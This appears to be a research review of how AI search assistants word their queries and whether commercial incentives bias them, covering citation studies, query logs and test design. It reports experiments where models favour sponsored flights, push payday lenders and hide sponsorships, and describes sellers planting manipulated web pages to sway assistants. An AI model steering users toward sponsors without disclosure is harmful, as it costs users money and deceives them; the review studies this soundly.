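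The same study compared the kinds of sources the systems cited for 300 questions about consumer electronics. A third were informational ("How do OLED TVs work?"), a third asked for comparisons ("Best budget noise-canceling headphones under $200") and a third were about buying a product ("Buy Apple AirPods Pro 2 near me"). The researchers sorted the cited websites into brand sites, independent media (which they call "earned") and social sites such as Reddit.

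For comparison questions, independent media made up 59% to 86% of the AI systems' citations, while 41% of Google's results were social sites. For purchase questions, the AI systems cited brand sites much more often, at 52% to 68% of their citations. For informational questions, the AI systems differed widely in what they cited.

This comparison changes the user's intent along with the wording, so it does not show that commercial wording alone leads to commercial sources. The study counted the pages the systems cited but did not examine the queries they wrote.

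A magazine can be independent of a manufacturer and still carry affiliate links, so the high share of independent media for comparisons is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers' example of an independent outlet is forbes.com, which was also one of the most common websites in Bevendorff and colleagues' results for product reviews. The share of citations from publishers with an interest in a sale is probably higher than the share from brand sites, but the difference can't be calculated from the study.

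The same four researchers reported in an earlier preprint, *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), that AI search services also differ in how sensitive they are to the wording of users' requests. This finding does not cover the search queries that an assistant then writes itself.

### How much the results shape the answer

A badly worded query can affect an answer more when the assistant has fewer other pages to draw on. In the donated conversations that Amani and colleagues studied, a message that led to a search produced an average of about 43 results on ChatGPT, 41 on Grok, 17 on Claude and 14 on DeepSeek. Dividing the average number of results per query by these totals suggests that a single query supplied about a fifth of the pages on Grok, a third on ChatGPT and more than half on Claude. Claude would therefore have fewer other pages to compensate for a poor query, unless it detected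 the problem and searched again.

The search engines behind the assistants also return some websites much more often than others. The ten most common websites accounted for 21% of all results on ChatGPT and 32% on Grok. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on both, but Amani and colleagues found neither in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform that combines social media and shopping, was prominent only on DeepSeek.

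This limits what good wording can achieve. Suppose the only page showing that the free webinar service can share a screen is a Reddit post. The specific query could find it on ChatGPT, but if Claude's search engine does not return pages from Reddit, no wording would find it there. The two assistants could then send the same query and give different advice. Anyone who compares their answers without seeing the search results might wrongly blame the wording.

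An assistant cites only some of the pages it receives. Claude cited about 20% of its results and DeepSeek 34%, much more than ChatGPT or Grok. The cited pages generally came from more popular websites than the results as a whole. Amani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for authoritative sources, but a popular website can also be a large shop or a publisher that earns affiliate commissions.

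The researchers also broke the answers into claims and checked each one against the retrieved pages. Between 30% and 46% of claims had support in the citation directly after them. Others had support in a citation elsewhere in the answer, or only in results that the assistant had not cited. At least 15% to 20% had no support in any retrieved page and may have come from the model's own knowledge. On ChatGPT, these unsupported claims averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.33 for claims supported only by uncited results and 3.47 for claims supported by the citation directly after them.

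Most claims matched a retrieved page, so the results probably have a large influence on the answer. But a match does not prove that the assistant took the claim from that page. For example, the model could have produced a product's price without using the search results, and a retrieved page could happen to confirm it. Matching also does not show whether an answer with well-supported claims omitted a fact that would have changed the user's choice, because no retrieved page contained it.

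Different pages do not always lead to a very different answer. Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries twice, about two months apart. The two sets of pages behind Google's AI Overviews had only 18% in common, yet the answers covered a similar range of topics. This suggests that rewording a query could bring up different pages without changing the general outline of the answer. However, a broad comparison of topics would probably not detect a missing detail. For example, two answers about webinar services could both cover price, audience size and screen sharing, but only one might be wrong about the free service.

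Answers also change when the wording stays the same. Kirsten and colleagues asked five AI search systems questions that call for a yes, a no or a mixed answer, and repeated them after five minutes. They set randomness to zero where the system allowed it. Between 9% and 27% of the answers still changed, depending on the system. Google's AI Overview first answered no when asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, then answered yes five minutes later. To show that wording has a real effect, a study would have to find that rewording questions changes more answers than repeating them does.

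Google's top ten results all pointed to the same answer for only 16% of these questions. A user reading the list of results might notice that the sources disagree, but an assistant usually combines them into one answer, which can hide the disagreement.

### What the model already knows

An assistant can name a brand without searching, because the model learned about many companies and products during training. If the model never sent a query, bad query wording cannot explain its recommendation. When Kirsten and colleagues tested GPT-4o with search as an optional tool, it cited less than one page per prompt on average, although the prompts included shopping questions such as "crocs worth it".

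Even when an assistant searches, it can add names from its existing knowledge that the results do not contain. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from web pages and asked it to rank well-known products, such as the best SUVs to buy in 2025. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings did not appear in any of the excerpts. When GPT-4o ranked Toyota or Honda, the brand was nearly always in the excerpts, but Cadillac was missing in 58% of the cases where GPT-4o ranked it, and Infiniti in 73%. Some of the missing names may have appeared elsewhere on the same pages, but GPT-4o was given only the excerpts.

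To find out how much the excerpts influenced the rankings, the researchers shuffled the order of the excerpts in one test. In another, they swapped two names throughout the excerpts, so that praise for one product became praise for the other. They ran both tests on well-known products and on less familiar subjects, such as family lawyers in Toronto, and measured how many places the names moved on average.

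| Change to the excerpts | Well-known names | Less familiar names |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled order | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Shuffled order, model told to use only the excerpts | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Two names swapped | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on its own knowledge for famous names and mainly on the retrieved text for obscure ones. The two columns support this, since rankings of less familiar names moved much more. The swap is weaker evidence, because it moved the names only slightly further than shuffling did, so much of the movement could reflect an unstable ranking. The instruction to use only the excerpts provides stronger evidence. With it, the model's rankings of less familiar names hardly changed with the order, which suggests that the text was enough to determine them.

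If this pattern holds for other models, wording should matter most when the right option is little known. An assistant would probably mention a famous paid service whatever it searched for. But the search results may be its only source of information about a small free one, so if the query misses the help page, the answer could leave that service out. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may weigh retrieved text differently.

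### A webinar conversation with Claude

*How Search Grounding Biased an LLM Against YouTube*, a blog post by the search-optimisation firm Dejan, describes a real conversation that resembles the invented webinar example. Dan Petrovic, who wrote the post, asked Claude for a quick way to host a webinar with his camera and screen, record it and let an audience join. Claude searched the web and recommended StreamYard, Livestorm, Zoom, Riverside and Zoho Webinar. It mentioned YouTube, which is free, only as a place where StreamYard can broadcast.

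When Petrovic asked about YouTube, Claude told him he would need separate software to share his screen. According to Petrovic, Claude's sources were mostly sellers' blogs and lists of the "best webinar software 2026". He then told Claude to use only official Google sources and asked whether YouTube supports screen sharing. Claude found a help page describing a screen-sharing button and withdrew its earlier claim. In a new conversation, he told Claude from the start to rely on each service's own documentation, and Claude's assessment of YouTube was much more favorable.

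This is one person's account of a few conversations, published by a firm that works in search optimisation. Petrovic points out that his new instructions made two changes at once, restricting the sources and telling Claude to be even-handed. He also suspects that the false claim came partly from Claude's training, since YouTube's webcam option had long lacked screen sharing. If so, the sellers' pages might have confirmed an outdated claim that Claude would have made anyway.

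Some of Claude's criticism of YouTube was also useful. Turning on live streaming there for the first time can take up to 24 hours, which matters to someone who wants to start quickly. Including paid services was reasonable too, because Petrovic's first message did not say the service had to be free.

The post shows Petrovic's messages and Claude's answers but not the search queries. The lists among the sources would fit a general query like "best webinar software 2026", but a more specific query could also have returned them.

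## Testing for commercial bias when the user's intent is the same

Even if Petrovic had seen a query for "best webinar software 2026", it would not have proved that Claude favoured sellers. He had asked for a way to host a webinar, and many people who ask that want a list of products. To show commercial bias, a tester has to show that the wording left the user worse off, which requires a measure of how useful a search is to a particular person.

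### What a fact is worth

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed such a measure in *Information Value Theory* (1966). He compared the best choice a person can make before learning a fact with the best choice they can make afterwards:

value of information = E[ max u(a, x) ] − max E[ u(a, x) ]

Here a is one of the options, x is the unknown fact, and u(a, x) is how much option a is worth to the person if the fact is x. E is the average over the possible values of x, weighted by their probability, and max picks the best option. The person learns the fact before choosing in the first term, but has only the averages to go on in the second.

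In the webinar example, suppose the paid service is worth 60 to the user after subtracting its price. The free service is worth 100 if it can share a screen without extra software and 0 if it cannot, and the two cases are equally likely.

| What the user does | Free service can share | Free service cannot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the paid service now | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Takes the free service now | 100 | 0 | 50 |
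| Learns the fact, then chooses | 100 | 60 | 80 |

A user who has to choose now takes the paid service and gets 60. A user who learns the fact first gets 80 on average, so learning it is worth 20. A list of paid tools that doesn't reveal the fact is worth nothing here, because the user would still take the same paid service.

Such a list could still be valuable. If it turned up a paid service worth 75 to this user, the list would be worth 15. The fact about screen sharing would then add another 12.5, less than before because the user would have a better alternative.

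The value of learning whether the free service can share a screen also depends on what the user already believes. It would be only 3 if they were 95% sure that it can. The value is highest, at 24, when they think the chance is 60%, because the two services are then equally attractive.

The source also has to be reliable. If screen sharing on the free service is initially as likely to work as not, a page that gives the right answer 90% of the time is worth 15. A page that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after reading there that screen sharing works, the user could expect the free service to be worth 60 on average, no more than the paid one. An outdated help page can therefore be useless even when it covers the right subject.

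Nobody can observe these values for a real user, but a test only requires a list of the facts relevant to the decision ("deciding facts"), such as whether the free service can share a screen.

### Setting up the comparison

The tester begins with written descriptions of needs, like the short stories that Bailey and colleagues gave their participants. Each description covers what the user wants, what they already know and what options they have. Before running any test searches, the tester lists the facts that should decide between those options and finds at least one public page that establishes each fact, because no search can find a page that doesn't exist, however it is worded.

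Some of the needs should favour the paid option. For example, a user might expect 500 viewers, and the choice would depend on whether the free service is limited to 100 viewers. Without such cases, an assistant that always searched for free software would look unbiased.

The tester then writes several messages for each need, because any one wording may be unusual. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk, 2026) cites an earlier analysis by Żatuchin of 12,933 answers about 20 brands. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variation between individual answers, and the brand for 1.5%. A tester who uses only one phrasing in one language could mistake the effect of that phrasing or language for a property of the assistant.

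The tester changes only one condition between the two halves of the test. Each run starts in a new conversation with memory off, from the same location and at about the same time. If the test compares different models, they probably use different search engines, so the tester should also send both sets of queries to the same engine. Otherwise a difference in the results could come from the engine, as with the Reddit pages missing from Claude's results.

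The tester also sends each message many times. Monaco and colleagues asked each question 10 times. When they calculated the uncertainty of their results, they used the question as the unit rather than the individual answer, because ten answers to one question provide much less information than one answer to each of ten questions.

Finally, one group of people labels the queries without knowing which condition produced them, and another group checks the retrieved pages against the list of deciding facts without seeing the queries. Otherwise, a labeller might read "webinar software" as shopping when the query came from the assistant under suspicion, but as a neutral description when it came from another assistant.

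The test has two outcomes:

- **Share of commercial queries.** This is the number of queries that research, compare or buy products, divided by all the queries. The tester calculates it for each message and then averages, so that an assistant that sometimes sends 12 queries at once does not let a few messages dominate.
- **Share of deciding facts settled.** This is the number of listed facts that the retrieved pages answer correctly and clearly enough for the user to choose, divided by the number listed.

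In a hypothetical example, an operator adds one sentence to the assistant's instructions, and the tester runs the webinar message 20 times with the old instructions and 20 times with the new. The share of commercial queries rises from 30% to 70%, and the search results answer the screen-sharing question in 7 runs instead of 16. If the assistant uses the answer whenever it finds it, the average value to the user falls from 76 to 67 on the scale above.

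Neither outcome is enough without the other, as the possible combinations show.

| Change in commercial queries | Fewer deciding facts settled | As many or more settled |
|---|---|---|
| More commercial queries | Evidence of commercial bias | A commercial shift that did no measured harm, perhaps because sellers' pages held the facts |
| As many or fewer | Worse searching for some other reason | No sign of bias |

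### A benchmark or an incentive

A tester can use the same design to measure the assistant's searches against an outside benchmark or to check whether an incentive biases them. For the benchmark, people could, for example, write queries for the same needs, and the tester could count how many deciding facts those queries settle on the same search engine. To test the effect of an incentive, the tester compares the assistant's searches with and without a reason to favour a seller.

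Comparing an assistant's searches with and without a commercial incentive avoids having to define good searching, which a benchmark requires and people may disagree about. But the comparison misses any bias present in both conditions. If a model learned to add "best" to most queries during training, for example, it would do so with or without a sponsor. An assistant could also respond to an incentive and still search better than most people do.

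Researchers have run both versions of the test on recommendations. Monaco and colleagues used the benchmark that changing only a page's brand name should not change its rank. With web search turned off, they had four models rank five product pages for each of 24 questions, and changed only the names on one page. That page's average rank was 3.21 under its real brand and product name and 3.65 under invented ones. For the incentive version, *TourMart* (2026) describes a way to audit whether commissions lead travel assistants to steer users. Neither experiment examined search queries.

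### Eighty real requests

*From Prompt to Recommendation*, the source of the mascara example, provides the most direct evidence on what kinds of query an assistant sends. Its author, Benjamin Tannenbaum, discloses a financial conflict of interest, as he founded and runs Aiso Boost, which sells software for measuring how visible brands are in AI search.

In February 2026, Aiso compiled a dataset of 80 different requests from real users about legal services, technology, travel and beauty, and recorded the queries that ChatGPT sent.

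| Type of request | Requests | Led to a recorded search |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 23 | 18 (78%) |
| Informational | 55 | 2 (4%) |
| Other | 2 | 0 |

The 20 requests that led to a search produced 42 queries. The dataset labels 39 of them commercial, two branded and one informational. Both informational requests that led to a search produced a commercial query. Of the 18 commercial requests, 16 stayed commercial, one became informational and one became branded.

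The figure of 39 out of 42 is weak evidence of bias. Nine out of ten requests that led to a search were themselves commercial, so an assistant with no bias would also have sent mostly commercial queries.

Only the two informational requests can show whether ChatGPT turns informational requests into commercial queries, and two cases are too few to establish a rate. Even if this happened to only 16% of such requests, it would happen to both requests in about one of every 40 samples of two. The two may also be atypical, because ChatGPT ran searches for very few informational requests and was perhaps most likely to do so for those closest to shopping. Tannenbaum does not identify the two requests, so readers cannot judge whether a commercial query was a reasonable response.

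The labels also do not match the idea of commercial content very well. A user asked about document management for law firms, and one of ChatGPT's queries was "open source document management system for law firms free open source DMS". The dataset labels this commercial, presumably because it compares products. Yet it looks for free software, and in the webinar example a query like it could have led the user away from the paid service. (Tannenbaum prints only an excerpt of the request, so the user may have mentioned open-source software.)

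Similar queries also received different labels. The only query labelled informational is about what to look for in a mascara, while a query about the features of accounting software is labelled commercial. Both are searches for criteria that would help a buyer decide. Labelling the second query informational would barely change the total, bringing the count to 38 of 42. But relabelling a single query from one of the two informational requests could halve the apparent rate of conversion.

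The sample is also far more commercial than ordinary use. In a later paper, *Commercial Intent in Human–AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) counted the labels on 725,219 conversation records provided by Aiso. About 52% were informational, 0.3% were transactional (the user wanted to complete an action such as a purchase), and 5.8% were commercial, compared with 29% in the sample of 80. Nobody has checked the labels in the larger collection against human judgement, and its commercial share ranged from 4.9% to 6.4% across three batches.

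Informational conversations outnumber commercial ones in that collection by nine to one. If assistants searched for 4% of the informational requests and 78% of the commercial ones, as in the small sample, informational requests would account for about three in ten searches across the two groups. This estimate is rough because the 4% rests on two requests and the two datasets may use their labels differently. Still, a tendency to turn informational requests into product searches would affect many people even if it occurred in only a tiny share of all conversations.

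### Whether buyers explain commercial queries

An assistant may write most of its commercial queries simply because the user wants to buy something. The search instructions that Amani and colleagues reproduced for GPT-5.3-chat fit this explanation, since they direct the model to search when a request concerns physical retail products, including comparisons, price checks and general information. OpenAI released that model in March 2026, after Aiso collected the 80 requests, but if the earlier instructions were similar, they could account for much of the gap between 78% and 4%.

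If the explanation is right, queries should change when the user's need changes. Monaco and colleagues' experiment provides the best evidence that they do. The researchers took 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, based on what people in Italy search for on Google. They put each question to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar, either alone or after three sentences describing a buyer's stage of life, experience with the product and attitude to price.

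When the buyer wanted to spend as little as possible, at least one query contained a price word in 86% to 96% of runs in travel, sport, and fashion and beauty. Without a description of the buyer, the share was 25% to 46%, probably in part because some of the questions already asked about low prices.

The change in queries seems to have changed the sources too. Answers to the same question had less similar sources when the described buyers differed than when they were the same. The gap was 0.07 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 (no source in common) to 1 (identical sources). It shrank to between 0.01 and 0.035 after the researchers adjusted for how similar the queries were, so most of the difference in sources was associated with differences in query wording.

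These results support the innocent explanation, and they also show why counting commercial-looking words would be a bad test for bias. This buyer needs a low price, so dropping "cheap" from the query would make the assistant seem less commercial but serve the user worse.

All 80 questions in the experiment ask for something to buy or book, so it does not show what happens when a user only wants to know a fact. It therefore cannot establish that users' wish to buy explains all commercial queries. A stricter test would keep the topic and add a sentence such as "I already have this service and only want to know whether it can share a screen". If the assistant still searched for products at the same rate, the user's wish to buy could not explain those searches.

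Labeling intent is also difficult because one message can express several intentions. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk point out that the usual division into informational, navigational and transactional searches comes from the era of keyword search and fits conversations poorly. In one collection of 24,069 conversations with AI search systems, the researchers had to add secondary labels for messages with more than one purpose. The webinar user's message, for example, asks for a recommendation and also depends on a technical fact. Someone limited to one label could reasonably choose either type, and that choice would determine whether a product search counts as a shift.

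### Brands the user did not name

Branded queries are easier to count than commercial ones, because a labeller only has to check whether a name appears. Tannenbaum's larger dataset covers 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini models between June and September 2026. The answers come from 75 projects in which Aiso tracked how often the models mentioned a particular organisation. He left out every request that named the organisation, so any query that named it was branded.

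Each project tracked one organisation, whose name appeared in the queries for only about 1.1% of the GPT answers and 1.5% of the Gemini answers. These figures leave out queries that named only its competitors, so the share of answers with any branded query must be at least as high and is probably much higher.

When the organisation's name did appear in a query, the answer usually mentioned it.

| What the search record contained | GPT answers that mentioned the organisation | Gemini answers that mentioned the organisation |
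|---|---|---|
| Neither a branded query nor the organisation's own website | 2.8% of 15,524 | 3.8% of 13,801 |
| Its own website only | 49.0% of 1,769 | 58.4% of 3,415 |
| A branded query only | 64.4% of 59 | 84.8% of 33 |
| Both | 91.4% of 128 | 100% of 231 |

Naming a brand in a query may put it into the answer, since the query brings up pages about the brand. But the model might have been about to recommend the brand anyway and searched for it to check the details. The same knowledge would then explain both the query and the answer. Tannenbaum describes the associations as predictive, not causal.

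He also compared repeated runs of the same request, which removes lasting differences between brands and between requests. In groups of runs where only some queries named the organisation, the odds of a mention were 8.6 times as high with a branded query on GPT (81 groups) and 58.9 times as high on Gemini (170 groups). This comparison is stronger, but it still cannot separate the two explanations, because a model that happens to favour a brand in one run may put it into both the query and the answer.

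An experiment could test whether naming a brand in the query affects how often the answers mention it, by deleting the name before the query reaches the search engine. If the answers still mentioned the brand as often, the name in the query had made little difference. Operators could run this test on their own assistants, and researchers could run it on open models.

Monaco and colleagues examined where brand names first appear in a search. None of their questions named a brand, so any brand in GPT-5.5's first queries came from neither the user nor a web page. They divided the brands in each sector into five groups by how often people in Italy search for them on Google. In travel, 45% of the mentions of brands in the most-searched group were of brands already named in GPT-5.5's first queries, compared with 7% in the least-searched group. In insurance, the shares were 8% and 1%. The differences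 in sport and in fashion and beauty were not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that a current model puts well-known names into its queries without being asked. According to Monaco and colleagues, Chen and Koudas had already observed in *What Drives AI Citations?* that models add brands they know to their queries. This may not harm users. One question in the experiment asked for the best Italian cruise companies, and a careful person might well begin by checking the largest ones by name. Users would be harmed if a small company suited them better and the model never searched for it, but the researchers did not measure this.

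### Why answers cannot stand in for queries

Many more studies examine the brands assistants recommend than the search queries they send. Recommendations are easier to collect but a poor substitute for queries, because models also name brands from memory.

In Monaco and colleagues' experiment, the models mentioned popular brands more often than less popular ones, whether or not they could search. For a brand that people searched for ten times as often on Google, the share of answers mentioning it was 0.87 percentage points higher with search off and 0.89 points higher with search on. Auditing the answers would have shown the same preference in both cases, even though the models wrote no queries when search was off.

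Tannenbaum's ChatGPT runs suggest the same thing. He asked ChatGPT 16 questions about decisions that parents face, 10 times each, for an organisation that wanted to know how it compared with its competitors. Forty of the 160 answers had no citations. One competitor appeared in 30 of those 40, another in 28, and the organisation in none. ChatGPT may have searched the web without citing anything, so these answers do not prove that the names came from the model's memory.

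*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compares answers with their search traces and counts the recommended brands that appear in none of the queries or the returned website addresses, titles and excerpts. A high share of such brands suggests that the model recommended them from memory, but does not prove it, because the full text of a page could have named a brand without the researchers recording it. A low share is weak evidence that the recommendations came from the search, because famous brands often appear in results by coincidence.

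When the user's intent is held fixed, this count would help locate a problem. If the paid webinar service appeared in the answer but in none of the queries or results, wording the queries differently might not have kept it out, though a better query could still have found the missing fact about the free service.

### The missing study

No published study appears to have kept the user's need fixed, changed one other condition, and checked whether a deployed assistant's searches established the facts that mattered. Monaco and colleagues came closest. They repeated identical questions, recorded the queries and, in one of their buyer descriptions, changed only the sentence about price. But that sentence is part of the user's need, so the experiment tests whether queries respond to the need, not whether they drift when it stays the same. They also had no list of important facts to check the searches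 against.

*Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) covers about 37,000 runs in 19 commercial sectors but excludes non-commercial subjects and medical, legal and financial advice, so it cannot show whether assistants turn informational requests into shopping. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compares the sources used by six AI search systems and two conventional engines on 55,936 questions, but leaves the influence of commercial incentives to future research.

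Larger collections of queries exist, but most lack something the test needs. Ning and colleagues' logs lack the users' conversations, so nobody can tell what the user wanted. Żatuchin and Dzemesjuk's collection has about 5.2 million queries, each attached to one of roughly a million invented buyers with stated needs. A language model wrote them, however, so they show what a model expects buyers to type and not what assistants send to search engines. The buyers' needs could still be useful as raw material for test descriptions, and the researchers have published a subset of 14,955 buyers. (Dzemesjuk works for a company, Rankfor.AI.)

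Tannenbaum proposes an experiment that would provide much of what a test for commercial bias needs. He suggests recording the full request, the model version, every query and every result, then changing one stage at a time over many repetitions. He wants to find out what makes a brand visible, so a test for bias would have to add the deciding facts.

Amani and colleagues probably already have the data for a partial answer. Their scheme for labelling queries by purpose also covers users' messages. Among searches where both the message and the query are labelled, they could report how often an informational message led to a commercial query. That would replace Tannenbaum's two cases with a far larger number from everyday use.

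The labels would be imperfect but usable. In a check of 30 items, three people agreed with one another 78% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. The language model's label matched the majority's in 93% of cases. Some of the disagreement probably comes from messages with more than one purpose.

Their experiment that gave the same 1,000 messages to four models would be even more useful, because the user's words are already held fixed. All four models ran searches in response to roughly 130 of the messages, producing 1,563 queries in total. Labelling these queries would show whether one model turns the same requests into product searches more often than another. To find out whether users lost anything, someone would still have to list the deciding facts for each message and check them against the results.

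Outsiders cannot run this test on the donated conversations because Amani and colleagues promised the donors not to share them. They also plan to delete the conversations within three years of finishing the study.

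## What could push queries towards commercial content

Even a clear finding that an assistant's queries favour sellers would not show why they do. Suppose the assistant searches for "best webinar software 2026" to answer the webinar user. The model may have learned the phrase from the web, or taken its words from a seller's page in an earlier round. The harness instructions may have mentioned a sponsor, training may have rewarded searches that led to sales, or an advertisement in an earlier result may have prompted the search. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The evidence for most of them comes from behaviour other than searching, mainly from what assistants recommend.

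### Four tiers of influence

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the recommendation or selection of a particular product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the situation, including the conversation and any query. π is an intervention, such as a payment from a sponsor, and ∅ means no intervention. "do" means that someone makes the change deliberately, as in an experiment. If an assistant recommended the paid webinar service in 70% of runs with a sponsor and 50% without one, the influence would be 20 percentage points.

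This is the incentive version of the test described earlier, so it also misses any bias that is present with and without a sponsor.

The push towards commercial content can come from an advertiser, from an operator that favours its own products, or from outsiders who plant text where the assistant will read it. Qiu and Mei sort the possible effects into four tiers, from easiest to hardest to detect.

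| Tier | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Product advertising | Which product the answer names | The answer recommends a sponsor's webinar service |
| 2. Content framing | Which category or angle the answer emphasises | A treadmill maker pays for advice to buy a good treadmill |
| 3. Behavioural redirection | What the user or assistant does next | The assistant looks for hotels on one booking site and not another |
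| 4. Preference shaping | What the user comes to want over time | The assistant favours certain brands across many conversations |

Qiu and Mei list search parameters and filters as a point where framing can enter when an assistant uses tools, because they affect which options the assistant has to work with. Query wording fits in this category. The choice of tool belongs to the third tier and can have a more drastic effect, since an assistant that searches only one booking site cannot find hotels listed elsewhere. Similarly, a query restricted to the paid webinar service's website would exclude the free service.

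The classification shows where biased queries would fit, but Qiu and Mei did not measure any. They describe much of the evidence for the upper three tiers as showing that such influence is feasible.

### Habits learned from the web

A model can favour commercial wording because of the text it learned from, even without a sponsor. Monaco and colleagues found well-known brands in GPT-5.5's first queries, and these names most likely came from training.

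The evidence is weaker for phrases such as "best webinar software". Publishers of affiliate lists use these phrases constantly, so a model has read them many times. But people also type them into search engines, and a model that learned to search like an ordinary person would use them too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training two small models on text that differs only in whether it includes affiliate pages, then comparing their queries for identical messages.

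Such a habit would fall outside Qiu and Mei's definition of influence unless someone had deliberately caused it, though the effect on the user may be the same. They acknowledge that commercial framing is hard to distinguish from a model's own biases, because both work through emphasis and omission.

### Commercial pages that feed the next query

An assistant that searches more than once can pick up a seller's wording from one set of results and use it in the next query. In the webinar example, the first query might return a list that recommends a paid service for its "studio-quality recording". If the assistant then searches for the service's name and that phrase, the second set of results will contain more of the seller's own pages. The assistant could then base its recommendation on recording quality, which the user never asked about.

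The studies by Amani and colleagues and by Ning and colleagues found signs that real queries reuse words from search results, which is the first step of this process. Neither study counted how many of those words were commercial, so the drift towards sellers remains an inference. The drift also requires more than one round of searching, which was common for GPT-5.4 Thinking but rare for GPT-5.5 Instant.

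A follow-up search based on a seller's page can also help the user. For example, if a pricing page mentions a free plan, the assistant could search again to check whether the plan includes screen sharing.

Sellers have a reason to influence what assistants read. Qiu and Mei cite an experiment by Nestaas and colleagues in which manipulated web pages made Bing's assistant 2.5 times as likely to recommend a camera. In another, by Aggarwal and colleagues, website owners increased their pages' visibility in AI answers by up to about 40%, for example by adding quotations and statistics. Neither experiment tested whether the pages changed the assistant's next query, but both show that sellers can influence an assistant without paying its operator, so a ban on advertising would not remove this influence.

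### Instructions from the operator

An operator could also ask the model to favour its commercial partners. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how 23 models from seven families respond to such a request. Each model played the assistant of a flight-booking site. Its instructions named sponsoring airlines and included a suggestion, not a strict rule, to prioritise their flights. A user then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model could recommend either a sponsored flight or one that cost roughly half as much.

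Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of user. They drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the result. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

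Users whose messages suggested a well-paid occupation received the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for users who seemed poorer. Letting the models reason first raised the rate by about 17 percentage points for the richer group. It lowered the rate by 9 points for the poorer group, but that decrease was not statistically significant overall.

In a second experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up the sponsored alternative every time and GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials. Across all the models, 65% of the replies that mentioned the alternative did not disclose the sponsorship. (The paper's figures for Claude 4.5 Opus conflict. With reasoning on or off, its table gives rates between 56% and 90% for bringing up the alternative, while the text gives 28% and 50%.)

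This is the nearest thing in the study to a branded query, because the model introduced a company that the user had not mentioned. The equivalent in a search would be looking up a sponsor after the user had named a rival. But the models were given the flights, so they had nothing to search for. Wu and colleagues tested only instructions, and say that further tests should add retrieval and tool use.

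A third experiment used two other kinds of sponsor, a study service and payday lenders. When users asked for help with a maths problem, every model tried to solve it, but Grok 4.1 Fast also mentioned the study service in 47% of replies and Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%. GPT-5.1 never mentioned it. When users were in financial trouble, GPT-5.1 recommended a payday lender in most replies and Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. A model that rarely promotes one kind of service can often promote another, so it is risky to predict its queries from its recommendations.

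### Obedience or profit

The models could be following a request, or they could be trying to earn money for the operator. Wu and colleagues examined this by varying the commission (1%, 10% or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000). They described each model's choices with the formula

P(sponsored) = σ( α + β · (p − s)/w + γ · r · s )

Here s is the price of the sponsored flight, p is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth, and r is the commission rate. The function σ turns any number into a probability. α reflects the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β its sensitivity to the user's extra cost, and γ its sensitivity to the operator's commission.

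Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo with 1,200 trials in *Just Ask for a Table*. The model recommended the sponsored flight in 10% to 15% of trials when the user had $500, and in 88% to 93% when the user had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 5 percentage points and did not consistently raise it.

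These results are more consistent with models following instructions than with models seeking profit. If the same is true of search queries, the main risk from this cause would be an instruction to favour a partner, and the size of the operator's commission would matter less. An auditor with access to the harness instructions could look for such an instruction, but outsiders rarely have that access.

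*TourMart* reports a smaller effect in simulated travel bookings. A language model that had been told about the commission wrote messages recommending travel packages. A second model, playing the traveller, assessed each message, and a fixed rule converted its assessment into acceptance or refusal. Acceptance was 7.7 percentage points higher than when the same travellers were shown the same packages in a plain factual template, a net difference of 11 out of 143 cases. With a different model as the traveller, the difference was 3.5 points and not statistically significant in the main sample.

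The travellers in these cases were close to changing their minds, so the effect would probably be smaller across all bookings. The template used for comparison also contains no sales language, so some of the difference could come from livelier writing rather than from commission.

### What users can do about it

Maier and colleagues repeated Wu and colleagues' experiments on ten open models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. They then added one sentence to the user's flight request and measured how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

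| Sentence added, in substance | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

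The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the sentence also includes an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open models, that instruction worked almost as well without a table. The experiment did not test a request for a table alone, so its results don't establish whether the table matters.

The starting rates are also less certain than they look, because they depend on which language model classified the replies. Three classifiers gave sponsored shares of 47%, 65% and 71% for the same 1,000 replies from the open models. An early version of the pipeline gave only 4.7%, because the classifier ran out of space before it could give a classification. The effect of the added sentences is more certain, since the average rates on the open models differed by less than 5 points between classifiers.

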